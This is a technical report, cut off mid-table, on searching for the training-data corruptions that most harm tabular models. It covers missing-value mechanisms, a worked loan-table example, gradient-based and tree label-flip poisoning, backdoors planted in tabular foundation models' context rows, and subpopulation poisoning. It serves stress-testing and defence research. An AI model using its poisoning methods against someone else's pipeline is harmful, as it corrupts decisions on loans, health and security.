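# Adversarial search for the training-data corruptions that most harm a tabular model

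## Why the pattern of errors in a training table matters

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that learns from a table. Each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant or a patient. The columns, or attributes, hold recorded information about the case, and one column, the label, holds the answer the model has to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid. Such models approve loans, trigger hospital alerts and inform parole decisions. Their training tables always contain some mistakes. This report covers how much damage those mistakes could do and how to find the most harmful ones.

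A training pipeline turns the raw table into a finished model through cleaning, imputation (filling in missing values, for example with the column's median), feature preparation, training, and sometimes a final adjustment of the outputs. Researchers evaluate the model on a test set of rows not used in training. Most studies corrupt only the training table and keep the test set clean, because they aim to measure how the model will perform on accurate data. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a model below 0.5 tends to rank positive cases below negative ones.

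The same number of errors can do almost no harm or a lot, depending on where they fall. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, put wrong labels into 15 tables and trained 22 kinds of classification model on them. A boosted-tree model built for robustness lost only a little performance with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. But when they concentrated the flips in one group of rows, such as patients living in poverty, and made one direction of error more common than the other, 7% of wrong labels reduced the AUC of a ResNet neural network by 4.4% on average. They chose these patterns because they looked realistic, and did not search for the most harmful one.

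### Missing values, wrong labels, absent rows

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes them go missing, a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a small table of heroes and their quests. If the gaps in the quest column don't depend on any value in the table, the quest numbers are missing completely at random (MCAR). If the quest number is missing whenever the hero's name starts with P, it is missing at random (MAR). If it is missing whenever it exceeds 5, it is missing not at random (MNAR), because the gap depends on the missing number itself.

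"At random" is an unlucky name for the middle case, because the rule there can be perfectly strict. The formal condition, as *Marformer* (2026) has it, is

P(R = r | X = x) = P(R = r | X_r = x_r)

where r is the set of attributes that are visible in a row and x_r are their values. In words, the chance of seeing exactly these cells depends only on what is in them. A doctor who orders each new test on the strength of the results already in the file therefore produces data that are missing at random, whatever the doctor's rule, because the rule has no access to results that nobody has yet. Where the condition holds, an analyst can predict the missing values from the visible ones and ignore the reason for the gaps.

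*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 35 error types, uses a looser definition, in which a value is missing at random if the gap depends on some attribute other than the affected one. The two definitions classify the gap differently when that other attribute is also blank. If the hero's name is missing in the same row, for example, the formal condition fails and the value counts as missing not at random.

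Label errors come in similar types. Some are random, as when a clerk occasionally clicks the wrong box. Jackson and colleagues also describe errors that depend on a feature. For example, clinics misjudge who has hypertension more often in poor areas, where people see doctors less. Other errors they describe depend on the true label, as when records list food stamp recipients as non-recipients more often than the reverse.

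Selection bias occurs when whole rows are missing for reasons related to their values. In the example of Bhadauria and colleagues, a company fails to record many of its contract workers' training certificates, so the table over-represents permanent staff. They measure the bias as the distance between the table's distribution and the expected distribution, and flag it when that distance passes a threshold. Someone has to supply the expected distribution, because an unbalanced table can be correct, as when a breast cancer table includes few men. Missing rows, unlike missing cells, leave no visible gap in the table, so finding them usually requires comparison with an outside source.

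### A table of 1,000 rows

A small example shows how the placement of errors can reverse a good model's predictions. A training table has one feature X and one label Y, both either 0 or 1. X might record whether a loan applicant has a steady job, and Y whether they repaid the loan.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 400 | 100 |
| X = 0 | 100 | 400 |

The model scores each case by the share of positives among training rows with the same X, which is 400/500 = 0.80 where X = 1 and 100/500 = 0.20 where X = 0. On a clean test set with the same proportions, a random positive has X = 1 with probability 0.8 and a random negative with probability 0.2. The positive scores higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If the model ranked the two groups in reverse order, the positive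 would score higher with probability only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the AUC would be 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

Now an adversary blanks out X in h of the 400 rows where X = 1 and Y = 1, and touches nothing else. The pipeline fills the gaps with the median of the visible X values. Those are 500 zeros and 500 − h ones, so the median is 0 as soon as a single cell is gone, and every hidden 1 comes back as a 0. After imputation the shares of positives are

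- where X = 1: (400 − h) / (500 − h)
- where X = 0: (100 + h) / (500 + h)

The learned relation reverses when the share for X = 1 drops below the share for X = 0:

(400 − h)(500 + h) < (100 + h)(500 − h)

200,000 − 100h − h² < 50,000 + 400h − h²

150,000 < 500h

h > 300

At h = 300 both shares are exactly one half, and the model does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. At h = 301 the shares are 99/199 = 0.497 and 401/801 = 0.501, and the AUC falls to 0.20.

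Hiding 300 cells at random does not have this effect. On average, 120 of them come from each of the two large groups and 30 from each of the two small ones. About as many ones as zeros remain visible, so the median depends on chance. Suppose it is 0. The rows that still show X = 1 are 280 positives and 70 negatives, a share of 0.80 positives, as before. The rows with X = 0, including the refilled ones, contain 220 positives out of 650, a share of 0.34. The order of the two groups is unchanged, and so is the AUC of 0.80. If the median is 1, the shares are 0.66 for X = 1 and 0.20 for X = 0, and a median halfway between also preserves the order. Hiding more cells would not change this. If a share q of all cells goes missing at random and the median is 0, the average share of positives in the X = 0 group is (0.2 + 0.8q)/(1 + q), which rises towards 0.5 as q grows but stays well below 0.8.

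The condition "X = 1 and Y = 1" is a pattern, a conjunction of conditions that selects rows to corrupt. Dropping either condition weakens the attack. If the adversary hides X in rows where X = 1, regardless of the label, positives and negatives disappear in proportion, the visible rows with X = 1 keep their positive share of 0.80, and the order never reverses. If the adversary instead hides X in rows where Y = 1, the attack works but takes more than 375 hidden cells instead of more than 300, because a fifth of them are in rows where X was 0. In Rubin's scheme, gaps that depend only on X are missing not at random, and gaps that depend only on the recorded label are missing at random. The supposedly worse mechanism is therefore the harmless one in this table, because the damage comes from the link between the gaps and the label.

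Other errors in the same 400 rows have the same effect at their own price.

| Corruption of rows with X = 1, Y = 1 | Share of positives, X = 1 | Share of positives, X = 0 | Reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide X in h rows, fill with the median | (400 − h)/(500 − h) | (100 + h)/(500 + h) | h > 300 |
| Flip the label in f rows | (400 − f)/500 | 100/500 | f > 300 |
| Delete d rows | (400 − d)/(500 − d) | 100/500 | d > 375 |

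For flips, 400 − f < 100 gives f > 300. For deletions, 5(400 − d) < 500 − d gives 1,500 < 4d, so d > 375. Deletion must affect more rows because it only removes positives from the X = 1 group, whereas hiding and refilling a cell also adds a positive to the X = 0 group.

The choice of imputation also changes the threshold. If missing cells were filled with the column's mean instead of its median, the threshold for a logistic regression on this table would be h = 375, the same as for deletion, because a cell filled with the mean adds nothing to the covariance between X and Y. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, give the general reason that the median is fragile here, which is that errors can move the median of a binary column from 1 to 0 but can shift its mean by no more than the share of rows they affect.

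The clean test set matters as well. If the adversary hides X in all 400 rows and the test data has the same fault, the evaluator computes an AUC of 0.60, and the model looks mediocre. On clean data the same model has an AUC of 0.20.

### The search problem

The example was small enough to solve by hand. The general problem is to find, among all corruptions that someone considers possible, the one that leaves the trained model with the lowest test score. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, lightly simplified, it reads

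c* = argmin over c in C of E[ Ψ( A(c(D_train)), D_test ) ]

Here D_train is the training table, c is a corruption of it, and C is the set of allowed corruptions. The pipeline A turns the corrupted table into a model, and Ψ is that model's score on the test set, which may be AUC, accuracy or a measure of fairness between groups. The main limit on C is an error budget, the largest share of rows that a corruption may affect. Zhu and colleagues cap the expected number of affected rows.

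The expectation E is there because a corruption usually involves chance. A pattern gives each selected row a probability p of losing its value, instead of listing 301 specific rows. In the 1,000-row table the pattern selects 400 rows, so p = 0.75 hides 300 values on average, and the AUC can fall on either side of the cliff depending on the draw. At p = 0.80 the average is 320, less than 1% of draws hide 300 or fewer, and the expected AUC is about 0.20. The corruption parameters are p and any numerical bounds in the conditions, such as the 30 in "age at most 30".

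Attackers and stress-testers both want to solve this problem. In its taxonomy, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. Indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to reduce overall performance, has the same objective as the stress-test above but a different set C. Poisoners want to escape notice, so they usually keep their changes imperceptible, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and the changes need not resemble any naturally occurring error. Stress-testers own the pipeline and want to know what an ordinary failure of data collection could do to it. Their corruptions have to be plausible, and preferably readable, so that someone who knows the data can reject an absurd pattern and run the search again. The two can still overlap. A poisoner might well prefer gaps that look like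 the result of a broken form, and NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying attackers with full knowledge of a system, although few real attackers have it.

A bi-level optimization problem contains an inner problem that must be solved to grade each candidate for the outer one. In the 1,000-row table with an error budget of 35%, the outer problem is to pick the attributes for the pattern, and the inner one is to pick the best p for that choice. The pattern "Y = 1" alone selects 500 rows, so the budget limits p to 0.70. That hides about 280 of the cells that matter, and the expected AUC stays at about 0.79. For "X = 1" alone, no p helps. For both together, p can go up to 0.875, and the AUC drops to 0.20. One can tell that the third pattern does the most harm only after solving all three inner problems. SAVAGE, the search system that Zhu and colleagues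 built, divides the work this way. In much of the older poisoning research, the inner problem is instead to train the model.

Black-box search runs the pipeline and uses only the resulting score. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals and no gradients, the slopes that indicate how a small change in the data would change the result. This is useful when the pipeline includes median imputation. In the example, the AUC is 0.80 for every h from 0 to 299 and 0.20 for every h from 301 to 400, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. The drawback is that every candidate requires a full training run. NIST uses "black-box" a little differently, for an attacker who can at most query a model that someone else has trained. That attacker cannot retrain the real pipeline a thousand times, but the pipeline's owner can, so black-box search in the sense used here suits a tester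 better than an outsider.

### Do real errors follow patterns?

If real errors fell at random, worst-case patterns would mostly be a concern for people who expect sabotage. Zhu and colleagues checked this on 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns that contained gaps. For each such column they trained a model to predict, from the other attributes, which rows had the gap. In 91% of the columns the prediction reached an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.)

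That is strong evidence against "completely at random", with two reservations. F1 overstates a predictor's skill when most of a column is empty. In a column with 90% gaps, guessing "missing" every time scores about 0.95. Some of the structure is also probably by design, since small children have no occupation for a census to record. Bhadauria and colleagues would not call such a blank an error, because no true value exists. Still, a pipeline that fills these blanks with a median treats them like any other gap.

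The census result does not show whether values are missing at random or missing not at random. Education may predict the gaps in an income column because it affects whether people skip the question, or because income does and is correlated with education. *QuAIL* (2026), a paper on training with corrupted data, describes both kinds of missing values as closer to real logging failures than completely random gaps are, and much harder to detect and repair.

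Jung and colleagues built MechDetect to tell the mechanisms apart. For a given column, it takes the table and an error mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks the bad cells, and trains classifiers to predict the mask in three settings. "Complete" uses the whole table as input. "Excluded" leaves out that column. "Shuffled" uses the whole table but scrambles the mask to give a chance-level baseline. Ten-fold cross-validation yields ten AUC values per setting, and a rank test compares them. MechDetect classifies the errors as completely at random if Complete does no better than Shuffled. If Complete beats Shuffled but not Excluded, the column's own values add nothing to the prediction, and the errors are classified as at random. If Complete beats both, they are classified as not at random.

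On 101 tables with planted gaps, at error rates from 10% to 90%, MechDetect identified the right mechanism 89.14% of the time on average. Errors not at random were the hardest to identify, with a median accuracy of about 86% at a 50% error rate, compared with 100% for errors at random. The Complete setting needs the true values behind the gaps. When Jung and colleagues gave MechDetect only the damaged tables, the median accuracy for gaps completely at random fell to about zero, because a blank in the input reveals the answer. The census analysis also lacked the true values, so it amounts to the Excluded setting alone and could go no further.

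The same group has since extended the scheme from missing values to errors in general. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a web tool for planting, cleaning and diagnosing errors, defines an error model by its type, mechanism and rate. The type is what happens to a cell, such as a wrong unit that makes a number ten times too large or a j typed for an h, and the rate is how many cells are affected. The mechanism determines which cells are affected and follows Rubin's classes: errors completely at random, at random and not at random. tab_err, the Python library behind the tool, implements all three. With these broader error types, MechDetect identified the mechanism correctly about 93 to 94% of the time for errors completely at random, at least 99% for errors at random, and only 71 to 73% for errors not at random.

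The cleaning results in CURED fit the argument that the placement of errors matters. The tool's cleaning method caught about 65% of the errors under each error mechanism, but cleaning improved the downstream model by 0.035 for errors at random and 0.029 for errors not at random, compared with 0.007 for errors completely at random. Most likely, these scattered errors had done little harm before cleaning.

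None of this measures how much a given pattern harms a given model. Jung and colleagues left the label column out of their MechDetect experiments, which was reasonable because they were studying the errors rather than the effect on a model. But in the 1,000-row table, the tie to the label reversed the model, and gaps that depended on the label alone, which count as "at random", were enough to reverse it.

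## Attacks that alter individual rows

In the oldest research on data poisoning, attackers picked rows one at a time, or added new ones, and tuned each row to do the most damage, without following a pattern. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks by whether they change the labels, the features or both. The altered rows need not look like ordinary mistakes, so these attacks are a poor guide to what a careless data process would do. But they give a good idea of how much a few rows can matter, and much of the field's mathematics comes from them.

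### The gradient through training

Suppose an attacker adds one row to a training table. The row's label is fixed, and the attacker can choose its features, x_c. The attacker also has some clean held-out rows and wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on them. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write this as a bi-level problem:

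outer: choose x_c to maximize L_val(w*)

inner: w* = argmin over w of L_train(w, x_c)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. L_train is the loss that the victim minimizes when training on a table that includes the new row. L_val is the loss on the held-out rows. The attacker uses a loss rather than the error rate because the error rate changes only in jumps, so it has no useful slope.

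Retraining for every possible x_c takes too long once a row has more than a few features. The attacker instead computes the gradient of the held-out loss L_val with respect to x_c, which gives the direction in which shifting the row's features raises that loss fastest. The attack shifts the row slightly in that direction, retrains, computes a new gradient and repeats.

For most models x_c affects L_val only through the trained parameters, so the chain rule gives

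dL_val/dx_c = (∂w\*/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_w L_val

The second factor is easy to compute. The first is the amount by which the trained parameters would shift if the row moved slightly, and there is usually no explicit formula for w\* to differentiate. The implicit function theorem gets around this. Training ends where the training loss is flat in w:

∇_w L_train(w\*, x_c) = 0

This is true wherever the attacker puts the row, because w\* is by definition the minimum for that row. As x_c moves, the left side has to stay at zero, so the two things that change it must cancel:

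M + H (∂w\*/∂x_c) = 0

M is the derivative of ∇_w L_train with respect to x_c, and H, the Hessian, is its derivative with respect to w. Solving for ∂w\*/∂x_c and substituting gives the outer gradient:

dL_val/dx_c = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_w L_val

Each factor has a plain meaning.

- ∇_w L_val tells the attacker which changes in the parameters would hurt the held-out predictions.
- H⁻¹ describes how far the parameters give way when something pushes on them. Where the training loss is nearly flat, a small push moves them a long way.
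- M describes how the push from the added row changes as its features change.

A model with a single parameter shows the formula at work. It predicts y as w·x and minimizes ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². In the clean rows Σ x_i² = 9 and Σ x_i·y_i = 9, so w = 1. The attacker adds a row with x_c = 1 and y_c = −1, which lowers w to (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The held-out set is one row with x = 1 and y = 1, and its loss is ½(0.8 − 1)² = 0.02. Then

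∇_w L_val = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

H = 9 + 1 = 10

M = 2·w·x_c − y_c = 1.6 + 1 = 2.6

dL_val/dx_c = −2.6 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.052

The attacker should increase x_c. Moving it to 1.1 should raise the loss from 0.0200 to about 0.0252, and retraining gives 0.0256. The loss keeps rising until x_c is about 18.5, where w is slightly below zero and the model no longer captures the relation. If no valid value of x exceeds 3, the attacker can only raise x_c to 3, which gives w = 0.33.

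The formula requires that H has an inverse and that training has reached the minimum. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023), which lists data poisoning among the uses of its theory, gives a sufficient condition. Each training step must be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two settings of the parameters closer together. Training then has a single end point and the gradient always exists. Gradient descent with small steps meets this condition for penalized logistic regression, but in general not for a neural network.

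### One mislabelled digit

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this approach against a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They copied a row from one class, gave it the other class's label, and moved it step by step along the gradient of the held-out loss. After each step they updated the SVM's solution without retraining from scratch, and they stopped when the loss no longer rose. They also computed the error for attack points across the whole plane on artificial data with two features, and found that the climb ended at a good local maximum.

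An SVM's training rows fall into three groups: those on the edge of the margin, those inside it or on the wrong side, and the rest. Only the first two groups affect the solution. The gradient formula is valid only while no row moves from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues had to take many tiny steps. If the added row moves into the third group, the gradient becomes zero and the attack stalls.

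Biggio and colleagues ran their main test on three pairs of handwritten digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. Each SVM had 100 training images of 784 pixels, and the attacker measured the held-out loss on 500 more. In the runs shown, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the flipped label alone did. The optimization visibly changed the images. For instance, it straightened the foot of the 7, making it look more like a 1.

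One bad row in about a hundred caused all of this, but the setting favoured the attacker. With 784 features and 100 rows, a single row has a lot of leverage, and the errors varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on other random samples. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data and controls the label of the added row. As they point out, a spammer can send any message but cannot decide how users will label it. Pixels are also easier to adjust than most table columns because grey values can change gradually, whereas an employment type has no values between "permanent" and "contract".

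### Cheaper gradients

For a model with p parameters, inverting H in the implicit formula takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². The largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 parameters, so its H would have about 200 billion entries. Some methods compute H⁻¹∇_w L_val without writing out H, but they still require training the victim to an accurate minimum at every step of the attack, and neural networks are rarely trained that far.

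Back-gradient optimization avoids the need for a minimum. It treats training as a fixed number T of gradient-descent steps with step size η, and differentiates through those steps in reverse. It starts at the trained parameters with two running quantities, dw = ∇_w L_val and dx = 0. Each backward step then updates both:

dx ← dx − η Mᵀ dw

dw ← dw − η H dw

Each backward step also reverses one training step by adding back the update that training subtracted, so the computer doesn't have to store the whole history of the parameters. After T steps, dx is the outer gradient. M and H appear only multiplied by a vector, and each such product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. In the one-parameter example, with η = 0.05 and w already at 0.8, each backward step halves dw. After five steps, dx is 0.0504, or 97% of the exact 0.052.

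Muñoz-González and colleagues tried the method on two security tables with 100 training rows each, one describing emails by the words they contain and the other describing programs by what they do. On the email table, when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 only slightly raised the error of the large network, which classified images of digits. Under the same conditions, the error of a logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% after ten random label flips.

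Back-gradient optimization still trains the victim, if only briefly, at every step. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, took training out of the loop by reversing the order of the problem. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, first fixes a set of bad parameters w, which a separate method produces by altering a trained model directly. It then looks for poisoned rows that would make w an end point of training:

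g_clean(w) + ε·g_poison(w) = 0

The two g's are the average gradients of the training loss on the clean and on the poisoned rows, and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean rows. The attacker adjusts the features of the poisoned rows until the sum is close to zero. Because w never changes, each step only requires gradients at w, and the victim trains once, at the end.

The equation also shows when the attack cannot succeed. In logistic regression, the gradient of a single row, multiplied by w, is never below about −0.28, whatever the row contains. If the clean rows contribute +0.14, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 poisoned rows for every clean one. Lu and colleagues call this threshold τ. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if features and labels can take any value, which is why a single row could ruin the one-parameter model above.

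| Victim | Clean accuracy | Poisoned rows per 100 clean rows | Loss from Gradient Canceling (points) | Loss from TGDA, a 2022 attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 3 | 22.97 | 2.79 |
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 10 | 63.83 | 4.01 |
| ResNet-18 network, photographs | 94.95% | 3 | 13.73 | 5.54 |

The target parameters for the logistic regression had a threshold of τ = 1.15, so the attacker could not have reached them with 3 or 10 poisoned rows per 100, but getting part of the way still did substantial harm. Much of that harm came from impossible values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, the loss fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points at 3 rows per 100, and from 63.83 to 26.77 at 10 rows per 100. In a table, a range check on each column would do the same.

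### Where the gradient fails

Back-gradient optimization requires a victim model whose parameters change smoothly during training, and the implicit formula requires a smooth training loss. Many tabular pipelines meet neither requirement because they contain steps whose output either stays the same or jumps when their input changes slightly.

Median imputation is one such step, as the sudden drop in AUC in the 1,000-row table showed.

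Row filters also make a poisoned row's effect change abruptly. If a cleaning script drops every applicant with a recorded income above 200,000, a poisoned row at 199,000 has its full effect and one at 201,000 has none. The gradient just below the limit does not reflect this drop, and the gradient above it is zero, which gives the search no direction back below the limit. An attacker who knows a simple limit can clip the row to stay within it, but this is harder with an outlier detector, whose limit depends on the data.

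In a decision tree, a third case, each split sends a row left or right by testing, say, whether age is at most 30, and each leaf predicts the majority label of the training rows that reach it. Changing one training row's age from 41 to 42 usually leaves the tree unchanged, but it occasionally changes a split, which may change everything below it.

The corruption is often a yes-or-no matter as well. An attacker cannot flip a label by 1% or hide a cell slightly.

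One way around this is to compute the poisoned rows for a smooth substitute model and hope that they also harm the real one. Muñoz-González and colleagues, who did not test trees, found that rows made for one linear classifier harmed another almost as much. Rows made for a linear classifier did less damage to a small neural network, and rows made for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

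### Label flips in trees

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) searches for harmful label flips without using gradients. The attacker knows the training data and the victim's settings, and may flip the labels of k training rows. Trying every set of k rows is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose even 10 rows out of 1,000. A greedy search would still grow about 2.5 million trees for 5,000 rows and 500 flips, because it retrains the tree on each possible flip, keeps the one that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats this k times.

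Timber chooses the same label flips as the greedy search but does less work to test each one. A tree picks each split by information gain, which measures how much the split helps separate the two labels. Flipping a single label rarely changes the best split near the top of the tree, where the choice depends on thousands of rows. At every node, Timber marks as "stable" the rows whose flip would leave that node's split unchanged. To test a flip, it follows the row down from the root to the first node where the row is not stable, and retrains only the subtree that starts there.

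Finding the stable rows takes little computation because a split's information gain depends only on the label counts on each side. Take a split that sends four positive rows and one negative row to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right. Its information gain is 0.16. Flipping a positive row on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, and flipping a negative row on the right lowers it to 0.07. Flipping the negative row on the left raises it to 0.44, and flipping a positive row on the right raises it to 0.31. These four numbers per split cover every possible flip, so Timber can use them to check whether any rival split would overtake the current one.

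A faster variant, TES, starts with the rows whose flips require the least retraining and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues attacked small random forests, which combine the votes of several decision trees, on four tables. The attacker flipped only positive labels, up to a tenth of the training set.

| Table | F1, clean | F1 after Timber | F1 after TES | Time, plain greedy search | Time, Timber | Time, TES |
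|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 15 min |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 37 s |

Attacks that ignore how the model works did less harm. On Musk2, the best of them left the F1 score at 0.49. TES also beat Timber there, which shows the greedy search doesn't always find the worst set of flips. Two defences helped, one that relabels rows to match their neighbours and one that trains many models on small samples and combines their votes. Each raised the F1 score by 0.15 on average but still left the forest about 0.16 below its clean score.

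The forests had at most 15 trees, and the method does not carry over to boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are among the most common models for tables. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so one flipped label can alter the whole sequence, and retraining only a small part of the model is not possible. Calzavara and colleagues can also show the owner of the Wine table which labels to flip, but that list does not describe a failure of data collection that the owner could recognize or rule out.

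### Models that read the table at prediction time

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, have no inner problem to solve. They are neural networks pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. Given labelled rows, called the context, and the rows to predict, the network returns its predictions in one forward pass, without training on the user's table. Testing a corruption therefore takes only a forward pass on the corrupted context. The gradient is also simpler. Because the context is an input to the network, ordinary backpropagation gives the effect of every context cell without using H.

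In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used such gradients in one experiment, moving context rows only in directions that a linear model ignores. The linear model's accuracy stayed the same, while TabPFNv2 lost 4.7 points. Their other corruptions followed fixed recipes. One of these, hub poisoning, flips the labels of the context rows that lie closest to the others. They expected it to hurt TabPFNv2 because that model behaves as if it predicted by a similarity-weighted vote of its context rows, so a mislabelled row in a dense region affects many predictions. For comparison, they trained an XGBoost model and an ordinary neural network on the same corrupted rows, using 24 tables.

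| Corruption of the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels of the most central rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Flip labels near the class boundary | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Add 50% noisy rows | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.7 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy, in points. Hub poisoning, in the first line, looks more like a general hazard than a weakness specific to how the foundation models form predictions, because XGBoost lost more than either of them. Biloš and colleagues read it as specific to those models because the neural network lost less. Replacing every value with its rank in the column did more damage than any attack listed, lowering accuracy by 8.0 points for TabPFNv2, 10.1 for TabICLv2 and 7.6 for XGBoost.

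In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared attackers with different powers on two tables of network traffic, where the model has to tell malicious connections from harmless ones. The context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious. The first attacker relabelled malicious rows as benign. On the CIC-IDS2017 table, with 20% of the labels flipped, TabPFN-2.5 still reached an accuracy of 0.989, while TabICL fell to 0.882. TabICL had still reached 0.992 with 10% flipped, and its results at 20% varied widely between the five trials. Results on the second table were similar, with 0.996 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.869 for TabICL. The XGBoost model in this experiment trained on clean labels, so the comparison does not show whether a conventional model would have been more robust.

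A more constrained attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context, and favoured those closest to the opposite class. This did no systematic harm, even when such rows filled 20% of the context. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy went from 0.998 to 0.996 for TabPFN-2.5 and from 0.998 to 0.997 for TabICL, and accuracy on the hardest tenth of the test rows did not fall steadily. Nassiri and colleagues limit the conclusion to this one way of choosing rows. The tables were also very easy, with clean accuracies above 0.99, and a biased choice might matter more where the classes overlap.

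A third attacker planted a backdoor by writing an unusual value into certain features of a few context rows and labelling those rows benign. With ten such rows out of 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 let through 96% of the malicious connections with that value, and TabICL let through more than 99%. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked one chosen prediction at a time using a single row, a copy of the target row with the wrong label. Across 30 tables, this reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and performance on other rows hardly changed.

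None of these three teams searched over patterns. Biloš and colleagues fixed their attack settings before evaluating any model, and Alparslan always used exact copies. Nassiri and colleagues flipped labels using a pattern with one condition, "label = malicious", but varied only the share of rows. A search could add a condition on a feature, such as connection length, and try many such conditions at many rates. Each candidate would take one forward pass, or eight with the default ensembles of TabPFN and TabICL.

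## Attacks that choose a subgroup first

Row-level attackers look for the rows that do the most damage. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) instead have the attacker first choose a group of cases to harm, then make the poisoned rows.

This attacker is fairly weak. They can add rows to the training table but cannot change or delete existing rows, or alter the cases the finished model will score. They never see the victim's training table or the model's parameters. They do have an auxiliary dataset, which is a separate sample from the same population, and enough computing power to train a similar model on it. They also know the loss function and, in most of the experiments, the type of model. Someone who submits records to a company that gathers data from many sources would be in roughly this position.

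### Target damage and collateral damage

A filter function F marks the group, with F(x) = 1 for cases inside it and F(x) = 0 for all others. Two numbers then describe an attack:

- target damage: the error rate of the poisoned model minus that of the clean model, for cases inside the group
- collateral damage: the same difference for cases outside the group

The attacker wants accuracy to fall sharply on the chosen subgroup and barely change on the other rows, so that someone who monitors only overall accuracy won't notice. Jagielski and colleagues measure both changes on test rows that the attacker has not seen.

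Suppose the attacker targets applicants with a steady job (X = 1) in the 1,000-row loan table, and the model predicts the more common label among training rows with the same X. The clean model is right for 80% of applicants in each X group. The attacker adds 301 rows with X = 1 and Y = 0, so the training rows with X = 1 have 400 positives and 401 negatives. The model then predicts "will not repay" for everyone with a steady job and is right for 20% of them. Target damage is 0.60 and collateral damage is zero.

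### Two ways to pick the group

FeatureMatch defines a group by exact attribute values. The attacker chooses some columns, such as education, race and gender, and every combination of their values is a candidate group. These groups are easy to describe, and a real attacker might want to target them.

ClusterMatch needs no such columns:

1. The attacker trains a neural network on the auxiliary dataset.
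2. They run each auxiliary row through it and record the values in the last hidden layer, which describe the row in the terms the network uses to decide.
3. They compress these values to a few dimensions and group the rows with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. They pick one cluster as the target. A new case belongs to the group if that cluster's centre is the nearest one.

On small photographs, the five worst-hit clusters had an average target damage of 32.7 points when the clusters came from the last hidden layer and 18.7 points when they came from the raw pixels.

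The second stage is the same for both methods. If the group has m training rows, the attacker draws αm auxiliary rows from the group, gives them the label opposite to the group's usual one, and adds them to the table. A poisoning rate of α = 2 therefore means two poisoned rows for every genuine row in the group. The poisoned rows have the features of real cases, so a range check on each column would not detect them. Jagielski and colleagues also tuned the features by gradient, but only on images, since few table columns allow such small adjustments.

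### Results on census data

The tabular experiment used UCI Adult, a table of 48,843 people from US census data. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacked model was a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, and its accuracy without poisoning was 83.7%. FeatureMatch defined subgroups by combinations of education, race and gender, and left out those with fewer than 10 or more than 100 rows. ClusterMatch used 100 clusters, and the clusters it harmed most had 41 to 48 rows on average.

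| Method | Groups averaged | Target damage, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureMatch | worst 1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
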